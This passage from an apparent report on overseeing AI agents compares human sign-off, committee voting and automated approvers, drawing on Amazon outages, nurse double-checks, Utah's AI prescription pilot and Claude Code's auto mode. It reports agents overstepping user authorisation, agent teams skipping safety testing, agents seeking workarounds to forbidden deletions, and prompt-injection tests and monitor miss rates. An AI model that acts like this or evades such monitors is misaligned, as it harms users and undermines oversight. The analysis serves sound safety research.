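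Other reporting gives AI a larger role. *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*, a forum post quoting Business Insider, refers to an internal review that listed Amazon's AI tool Q among the primary contributors to an incident on 2 March. This could be the same incident as the wiki one. If so, the dispute is partly about whether to blame the tool that gave the advice or the engineer who took it.

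Amazon does seem to have added some approvals. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes temporary controls on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that engineers had to document their changes more thoroughly and get additional approvals. Amazon's denial could still be accurate if these controls covered every change to those systems, whether or not AI helped write it.

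That would be a better rule than the one the Financial Times described, because a hand-written change to the payment system can do more damage than an AI-written change to an internal report. A senior engineer also might not have stopped the engineer who followed the wiki advice, since the reviewer would have had to know the page was out of date.

Briefly also lists "bypassed authorization requirements" among the causes that an Amazon executive identified. As with Kiro, the rules may already have required some of the necessary approvals.

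No public figures seem to show whether the 90-day controls reduced outages. A fall in outages would be hard to attribute to the controls, because companies tend to introduce them after an unusually bad week, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway. Amazon's engineering leaders describe a similar difficulty in a memo that Terkowitz published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (2026). They think it is best to judge engineers' work by long-term outcomes, but say these can take time to appear and are hard to separate from other trends.

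In June, Hembree reported in *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (2026) that Amazon's top security engineer considered human approval a broken model because people are inconsistent. This is one expert's opinion of human approval in general, not a finding about how the March controls turned out.

### A company that doubled its code changes

Much better data come from a mid-sized software company that let researchers study its records on condition of anonymity. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to each complete twice as many pull requests (proposed code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target after ten months, and the share of changes that engineers later reverted did not rise.

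The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests on which people left written comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

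These percentages hide how much work people were still doing. For every 100 pull requests before the target, the company later had about 310:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | About 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | About 150 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | About 100 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number they approved without comment tripled. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. A reviewer may read good code carefully and have nothing to add. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals doubled, which suggests that they had no extra time for careful reading. Approval fatigue could also explain this pattern.

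Reviewers seem to have checked AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. It received about 9% more human comments than other code by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to completion. The problem was the much larger amount of code to review.

Reverts did not become more common as human review declined. This is evidence that much of the lost review had not been catching the kind of faults that engineers revert. The AI reviewers may also have caught what people used to catch. The study by He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because the company introduced automated review for everyone at about the same time.

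Reverts are also a narrow measure of failure. Engineers revert a change only when they notice a fault and decide to undo the change, so security holes that nobody has found don't count. Such faults might take longer to find when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues also looked for extra bug fixes soon after AI-written changes and found no clear increase, but they warn that both measures miss incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The results are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

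Total disruption can also rise while the revert rate stays steady. If a company makes three times as many changes and the same share goes wrong, it has three times as many faults to deal with. The share of reverts fell slightly here, so the number of faults would have risen a little less than threefold.

These figures give a rough idea of how much reviewing the sign-off rule reported at Amazon would require. In early 2025, the average active developer at the company in He and colleagues' study opened about 21 pull requests a month. A senior engineer signing off everything from four such developers would have had to read about four pull requests each working day. By April 2026, the same four people would have produced more than eight a day, and the typical pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

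Human review has held steady in some settings. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when results are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active contributors may account for most of it.

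## Do several overseers do better than one?

Adding approvers can compensate for one person's mistakes if each examines the evidence separately, but the second person often relies on the first.

### How many votes to require

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended their earlier model of two checks in series to a committee of n people. Every member votes yes or no on every project, and it goes ahead if at least k of them approve. If each member approves a given kind of project with probability p, independently of the others, it goes ahead with probability

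the sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. Raising k stops more harmful projects and refuses more sound ones.

Suppose three engineers at the invented firm review every change, and each catches 80% of harmful changes and refuses 5% of sound ones. If any one of them can block a change, a harmful one goes ahead only when all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. If two must object to block a change, a harmful one goes ahead when at least two miss it, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%. If all three must object, a harmful change goes ahead when at least one misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%.

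| | Harmful changes that go ahead | Sound changes refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One engineer | 20% | 5% |
| Three engineers, any one can block | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three engineers, two must object | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three engineers, all must object | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of three engineers to object before a change is blocked leads to fewer errors of both kinds than relying on a single engineer. The third engineer needs to review a change only when the first two disagree, so each change takes about 2.1 reviews on average instead of one. If a review costs 2% of the gain from a sound change, as in the earlier example, the sound changes this rule saves from rejection are worth nearly twice the cost of the extra reviews.

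Letting any one engineer block a change would stop about ten more harmful changes in every 10,000 proposals, but would also reject 1,340 more sound ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful change loses the firm more than about 140 times what a sound one gains it. Requiring all three engineers to object to block a change makes sense only if the loss is less than about 1.8 times the gain.

Sah and Stiglitz show that a simple majority is the best rule when members are as likely to accept a bad project as to reject a good one, and the projects would break even on average without screening. A stricter rule is better when the projects are worse, or when members are more likely to accept a bad project than to reject a good one. A larger committee should require more approvals, but the increase should be smaller than the number of members added.

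Majority voting catches fewer harmful changes than a single reviewer would when the reviewers are inattentive. If each engineer caught 13.6% of harmful changes, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, a majority of three would catch 5%, because two people would have to notice the same problem. If any one of the three could block a change, they would catch about 36%. A majority of three does better than one reviewer only if each reviewer catches more than half of the harmful changes.

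### Three people and one summary

These figures assume that the engineers make mistakes independently. If all three instead read the same summary from the agent, and it hides the harm in 20 of every 100 harmful changes, each engineer can catch the other 80 and still have an 80% catch rate. But all three miss the same 20, so no voting rule can help. The middle column below shows a case where the summary hides the harm in 10 of every 100 harmful changes and each engineer independently catches 80 of the other 90.

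| Harmful changes that go ahead | Separate mistakes | Summary causes half of each engineer's misses | Summary causes all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any one can block | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| Two must object | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| All must object | 48.8% | 36.8% | 20% |

Stricter approval rules depend more on engineers having separate evidence. When any one engineer can block a change, a shared summary that hides 10 of every 100 harmful changes makes harmful changes about 13 times as likely to get through.

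### Two nurses, one answer

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before the first nurse gives it. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the drug and the dose with the patient's chart without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shares part of the answer beforehand, such as the name of the drug, and the second nurse may confirm what they expect to see.

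Researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients at a children's hospital in Sydney. The hospital's policy required an independent check for 3,563 of these doses and explained step by step how to do one. The nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%) and a primed one for 3,296 (92.5%). For the rest, they did an incomplete check or none.

The required double-checks made no detectable difference to the error rate. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without, counting departures from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the results are compatible with the odds of an error being anywhere from about a third lower to a fifth higher with a double-check. Each check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, which adds up to an estimated 133 nurse-hours a day across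 the hospital.

Checks that nurses chose to do had better results. When the policy let nurses decide, they asked for a second check on 416 of 1,577 doses. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 37 without. Nearly all of these checks were primed too. Less experienced nurses asked more often, so nurses may have asked when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. But this was not an experiment, and nurses who ask may be more careful in general.

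*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, only three of them good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 measured whether double-checking prevented harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to say two checkers are better than one.

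The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) objected in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that good studies are lacking but defended the judicious use of independent checks. The objection is reasonable because the Sydney study included too few independent checks to assess their effectiveness.

In a simulation trial published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs on sets of drugs with planted errors. A single nurse detected 66% of the errors, and two nurses checking independently detected 78%. If their mistakes had been unrelated and each had worked as carefully as when alone, two nurses should have found about 89%, so adding a second nurse produced roughly half the expected gain.

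Experienced nurses detected 63% of errors with single checks and 82.5% with independent double-checking, but nurses with less than five years' experience did no better with double-checking. These newer nurses detected 26% more errors when they were the only checker than when they were the first of two. Psychologists call this social loafing, in which people put in less effort in a group than they would alone.

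A second check can fail even when both people look at the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the two nurses checked the incorrect step together and did not recognise it as wrong.

Nurses have understandable reasons for treating checks as a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes hospitals where two registered nurses had to sign for each medicine. Nurses came to use primed checks to get the signatures when they were short of staff and time. One nurse explained that a familiar dose "was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer who has approved the same kind of restart 50 times could reason the same way.

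### Guards who know about each other

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who had compared the two theories of accidents, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his argument at length.

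One of Sagan's reasons comes from engineering, where a spare part can cause a failure that disables all the others, as when an extra aircraft engine catches fire and destroys the rest. Likewise, each added guard might be someone who will help the attackers.

His other two reasons apply only to people. Guards may slack off because they expect a colleague to be watching, whereas an engine runs the same way whether or not it has a backup. Extra protection can also encourage the people it protects to take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster joint. Managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to postpone the launch. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first, but the cold affected both.

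The official Challenger inquiry emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal. Sagan's account adds a reason why careful people might have felt safe going ahead.

How much guards slack off matters more than whether they do. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by varying one assumption. In Sagan's model a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each addition cuts everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If the site is safe when at least one guard does the job, the combined effectiveness is:

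| Guards | 15 points off per added guard | 15% cut per added guard | 5% cut per added guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn points out that nobody had published data on which curve is right. He adds that extra guards could make each guard more effective, since guards who expect attackers to outgun them may run away but might stand and fight in a larger force. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and slacking made this worse, but overconfidence did not reverse the benefit of adding guards.

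*Redundant Automation Monitoring* measured the effect in people who monitor automated systems, a task closer to approving an AI agent's actions. People who shared the job with a partner made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined results were no better than one person's. When they expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person.

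The voting rule determines how much less careful each member of a team can become before the team does no better than one careful person. Suppose the invented firm's three engineers each become less careful because they trust the other two. If it takes two objections to stop a change, the team loses its advantage over one careful engineer once each engineer's catch rate for harmful changes falls from 80% to 71%. If one objection is enough, the team keeps its advantage until each rate falls to about 42%.

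### When AI agents work in teams

AI agents can also neglect a problem that the whole team is responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000. It was impossible to do both, and the researchers wanted to see which goal the agents would sacrifice.

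Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, where the software had to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Testing one agent, or a team on a different task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will behave.

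Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because it seems to be someone else's. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did discover this. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the team structures at random but not the behaviours, so the analysis can't establish that the behaviours caused the gap.

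They then tried changing the teams. Peer review, review by the manager and review by dedicated reviewer agents did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety, or making agents escalate concerns to the manager. Some other changes had larger effects, shown here as the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team:

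| | Sepsis task | News task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| One agent named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The gains from the group chat on the sepsis task and from the safety lead on the news task could be due to chance. Only combining a safety lead with a specification worked fairly reliably across models, and even that fell short with one model on the news task. The lead, who could change any file, seems to have helped by making the team more likely to test the whole system and fix it. The specification hardly affected testing but seems to have made each agent more cautious in its own part.

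A higher safety score doesn't always mean better software, because software can catch every case of sepsis by treating every patient, including those who don't have it. The experiment shows how to make a team choose more like a single agent when two goals conflict, but some of the extra safety came from doing worse on the cost target.

### What carries over to people

The agents were building software, not approving actions, but if engineers approve only their own team's changes, there may also be nobody checking how those changes work together. Making every engineer responsible for the whole could fail, as it did with the agents. It is more promising to have one person test the combined result, with the authority to stop any change, though Srinivasan and colleagues tested this only on AI.

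People may neglect faults for different reasons than agents do. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, so an agent that ignores a fault in someone else's part of the work may be doing what it was told. A nurse who checks less carefully may be tired or short of time, or may trust a colleague. An instruction is enough to make an agent the safety lead, but a human lead also needs time and protection from managers who want the work finished. Feedback on individual performance made people monitor more carefully, but nobody has shown that it does the same for agents. The agents in each team also all ran on the same model, so they probably shared more blind spots than a group of engineers would.

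A second overseer is a useful check when they have their own evidence, decide before hearing anyone else's verdict, and know they will be held responsible for a problem they miss. For instance, before an agent deletes old files, the duty engineer could confirm on the server that a backup exists, while someone from the local team confirms that nobody still uses the files. Each could block the deletion for a reason the other might not see.

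If the firm instead posts every proposed change in a channel that five engineers can read, and lets it go ahead unless one of them objects, nobody is likely to feel responsible. Suppose each engineer reads a random quarter of the notices and catches 80% of the harmful changes among them. Together they catch about 67% of all harmful changes, while one named engineer who read every notice would catch 80% with a fifth less reading in total. If all five read the same quarter because those notices look alarming, the other three-quarters of the changes go ahead without anyone reading them.

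## When can an AI system be trusted to act without asking?

The invented firm could also review less by letting its agents take some actions without asking. It would then have to decide which actions to allow and how much evidence it needs before allowing them.

### Trust and habit

Trusting an AI system here means relying on it only as far as the evidence supports. People also stop checking out of habit, because checking is tedious and nothing has gone wrong so far. This trust and habit can be hard to tell apart, because an engineer who approves restarts without checking after studying 3,000 of them approves the same requests as one who is bored.

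Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. Users can do either without evidence that the agent is reliable. Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August they accepted 97%, so the refusal rate had fallen by more than half. This could be because the agent was proposing fewer bad commands or because users were reading the prompts less carefully.

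In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, describes how such habits form. People take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. But each week without an incident is also some evidence that the shortcut is safe, and the strength of that evidence can be calculated.

### What a clean record proves

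Suppose each of an agent's actions fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n actions in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n. After 250 actions without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. An agent that failed 1.2% of the time would get through 250 actions without a failure about one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but we would need a longer record to show that. One failure in the 250 actions would raise the limit to about 1.9%.

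Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on what a failure costs. The table shows how many clean cases the invented firm would need to be confident that an agent's unreviewed changes gain more than they lose:

| Loss from a harmful change, compared with the gain from a sound one | Failure rate at which losses cancel gains | Clean cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times, such as a bad restart | 17% | 17 |
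| 100 times | 1% | About 300 |
| 5,000 times, such as deleting the customer records | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

At 192 changes a shift, the firm could collect 17 clean restarts in a morning. Collecting 15,000 clean deletions would take 78 shifts even if its agents did nothing else, and a failure along the way could destroy the records. Keeping a backup would be much quicker. If the backup cut the loss from 5,000 times the gain to five times, the firm would need only 17 clean deletions.

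These figures assume that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share c of failures, the limit becomes about 3 ÷ (n × c). After 250 cases with no failures noticed, the limit is 1.5% if reviewers catch 80% of failures, and 8.8% if they catch 13.6%, the share that Anthropic's testers caught. A long list of approved actions is therefore weak evidence that a system can be trusted unless the firm knows how well its approvers were checking.

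### When the record stops applying

The calculation works only if future actions resemble past ones. A firm can't use an agent's record of 3,000 server restarts to judge how well it will move databases. A new version of the model may also fail on tasks the old one handled well, so the firm would need to start counting again, or at least rerun its old cases as tests.

Even when nothing changes, a clean record may not include the cases that matter most. If one request in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind, there is a 78% chance that 250 requests contain none. An agent that would mishandle every such request could therefore still have a perfect record. The firm would learn more by testing the agent on 60 made-up requests of that kind. If the agent handled all 60 correctly, that would show that it mishandles fewer than about 5% of them.

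Attackers are a bigger problem for the calculation because they look for requests an agent gets wrong. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic, tried to hijack Claude Code with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models running with the automated approver. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below about 0.4%. But the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4%. The firm had also tuned the attacks against an older model, so an attacker who could practise on the current models might do better.

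The same test is weak evidence that the automated approver itself helps. Even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If each of three models faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, and a drop from two to none could easily be chance.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying to build evidence in stages. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask an AI system made by Doctronic to renew an existing prescription for $4 (Nonalgorithmic, *Who renews your prescription?*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules during the trial.

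The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the system handles prescription renewals. A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system looks for a more recent prescription in an outside database and asks about side effects, other drugs and changes in health. It then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and its list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

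Under the agreement, a doctor must approve each of the system's decisions for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later tightened the first step. Each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to the second phase, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic had already described a separate count for each category to Fortune (2026) in January, but it said doctors would then sample only 10% of renewals, whereas the agreement requires them to check all of the next 1,000.

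Counting each group of drugs separately is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets are weak evidence about blood thinners. But the groups may still be too broad. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and the one for heart and blood pressure drugs contains more than 40 medicines. If that class counts as one group and patients request its drugs equally often, 250 renewals include about six of each. Even if all six are handled correctly, a failure rate as high as 39% is still plausible for that medicine. Much of the work is the same for every drug, so the other renewals are useful evidence too, but doctors could easily miss a fault that affects only one medicine.

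The new rule also switches from counting patients to counting prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* quotes the company as saying that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. One person's renewals share the same medical history, so 250 prescriptions may provide less evidence than 250 patients would.

### What the Utah doctors found

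The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own doctors had reviewed the system's decisions. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports work out as follows:

| | Requests |
| --- | --- |
| **System recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but a second would have renewed | 43 |
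| Neither doctor would have renewed on the information available | 22 |
| **System passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that it should | 193 |
| Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic's more widely quoted figure of 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor accepted it. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A fairer test would also send the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had accepted.

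Doctors also disagree with each other, so 100% agreement would be too strict a standard. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree among themselves. This is a better comparison, but agreement doesn't prove that a renewal was safe. The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so they could miss anything it had failed to ask about.

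That matters most for drugs that require blood tests, such as levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. In an article summarised by Nonalgorithmic, researchers found nothing in the public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. They wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see". The system asks patients whether they have had the right tests, but patients can be wrong.

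Doctors may not handle ordinary renewals much more carefully. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of renewals with little review of recent tests, although good national figures are lacking. Without knowing how often that process fails, we can't tell whether a 3% disagreement rate would be better or worse for patients.

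The failure rate is just as uncertain in more recent figures. Nonalgorithmic, citing the broadcaster KUER, reports that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and the system completed fewer than 600. Two doctors disagreed with the system on safety grounds in 13 of the renewals they reviewed. That is about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests, but over 2% if they reviewed only the completed ones. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events, and ten volunteer clinicians are now checking its figures for the state.

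These results are weak evidence of how the system performs alone, because seven months after launch it was still in the first phase, with a doctor approving every renewal. If the completed renewals are the ones that count towards the threshold, no more than two groups can have reached 250 by September. An early state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

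Changes to the system could make the record less relevant. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been overcautious about. If the system renews more borderline cases, it needs new evidence on those cases. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned more generally that suppliers may change a tool substantially after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

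It also matters who decides what evidence is enough, and when, because a pass mark chosen after the results come in is easier to meet. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had told it about the agreement only afterwards, and asked for the pilot to stop. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state has since set up a working group with the board. The state says a tool must ordinarily reach a numerical agreement rate before moving to lighter checks, but Doctronic's original safety protocol lists the rates to measure without giving a pass mark for any of them.

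### How Claude Code's automated approver works

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by risk before checking them. Anthropic lets the agent read files and search text without a check, because these actions change nothing. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because a record of earlier versions makes mistakes easy to undo. Users can exempt other specific actions, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any program.

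Almost everything else goes to a second AI model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. This model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the same model reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a few need the slower second stage.

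The automated approver receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the approver to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker could hide instructions in them. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the explanations and tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

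This design keeps the approver from depending on the agent's own summary, but it hides some useful facts. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did better when they saw a full log, so what helps a human approver may not help a software approver.

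### How often the automated approver is wrong

Anthropic's first published error rates, from March 2026, show what the second stage adds. The company used 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
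| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the software far less annoying but also less safe. If the invented firm ran 10,000 changes through the software, 100 of them harmful, the second stage would allow about 800 sound changes that the first stage would have blocked, and about ten more harmful ones. The first stage alone would be better only if a harmful change lost the firm more than about 77 times what a sound one gained it. The real threshold may be higher, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the job, so the firm loses little of the gain.

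The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly allowed it to overwrite the project's history. Clearer instructions from the user might prevent this mistake, but better detection of dangerous commands wouldn't, because the error is about what the user meant.

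Anthropic has since changed the software to refuse some actions, such as sending code or secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks for them in auto mode. The software also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked an earlier version, which Anthropic then strengthened. The miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

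The 17% in March, the 11% in the experiment with 1,053 testers and the 7% after Apollo's work each come from a different set of actions, so they shouldn't be read as steady progress. Anthropic's August announcement included no new result for the original 52 actions. It also included no new rate for blocking ordinary actions, so we can't tell how many more sound actions the stricter rules refuse.

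### What people should still approve

Brandwine argues that human approval "isn't necessarily the gold standard". He told The Register that people repeatedly asked to approve actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and soon a poor one. The Next Web reports that Amazon instead gives each agent its own identity, logs whom it is acting for, and holds the person who deployed it responsible. Amazon also bans destructive actions, caps what each agent may do, and narrows its permissions to suit the task.

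Anthropic's experiment supports much of his criticism. But participants in Yan's experiment did no better with fewer prompts, so asking less often may not be enough to make people careful.

There is less evidence for Brandwine's alternative. Limits on permissions work only if someone sets them correctly, which did not happen before Amazon's Kiro outage. Holding someone responsible may make them more careful when they deploy an agent, but it doesn't stop a harmful action already under way. Brandwine also says, without giving figures, that an agent forbidden to delete a database tends to look for another way to do it, and that explaining why the deletion would cause harm gives "dramatically better results". If this is right, a human approver should give a reason with each refusal.

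Mitchell and colleagues accept that people oversee agents badly and conclude that developers should redesign the agents. An agent could ask users to record their own decision before showing its recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence them. It could also finish a unit of work and present the changes together. Organisations could plant known errors among the requests and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training.

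Planted errors would measure how much a particular reviewer catches, which most of the evidence on approval does not. At the invented firm, ten planted changes a shift would add about 5% to the engineer's work. An engineer who caught all 60 over six shifts would probably be missing fewer than 5% of harmful changes of that kind. Knowing about the test might also make the engineer more careful, as people monitoring automated systems were more careful when they expected feedback. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse it to judge staff.

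Other redesigns have had mixed results. Hossain and colleagues' fuller displays helped people catch more harmful requests, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' redesigned record did not make people more accurate. Mitchell and colleagues expect skill to decline most when people supervise agents for months, but nobody has yet tested their whole package over that long a period. They also warn that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. Many users would probably switch such features off, as they have switched off permission prompts.

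Anthropic now uses software as the default approver but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Even a small improvement can justify a review when the possible loss is large enough, so this recommendation can be consistent with Anthropic's finding that human reviewers added almost nothing to the software. At the invented firm, the inattentive engineer reviewing after good software stopped one extra harmful change in about every 17,500 changes. If the engineer also refuses 5% of sound changes and each review uses up 2% of the gain from a sound one, review is worthwhile once a harmful change would cause a loss of about 1,200 times that gain. Deleting the customer records would cause a loss that large, but a bad restart would not.

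*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes some experienced users who already combine the automated approver with their own checks. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four agents at once and checks in on them when needed, but reviews their comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Chad Kunsman, at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks every action by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Both approve far fewer actions than they used to, and choose which ones to check by how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting its product, so they may not be typical.

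## Who is responsible for an approved action, and what does the law require?

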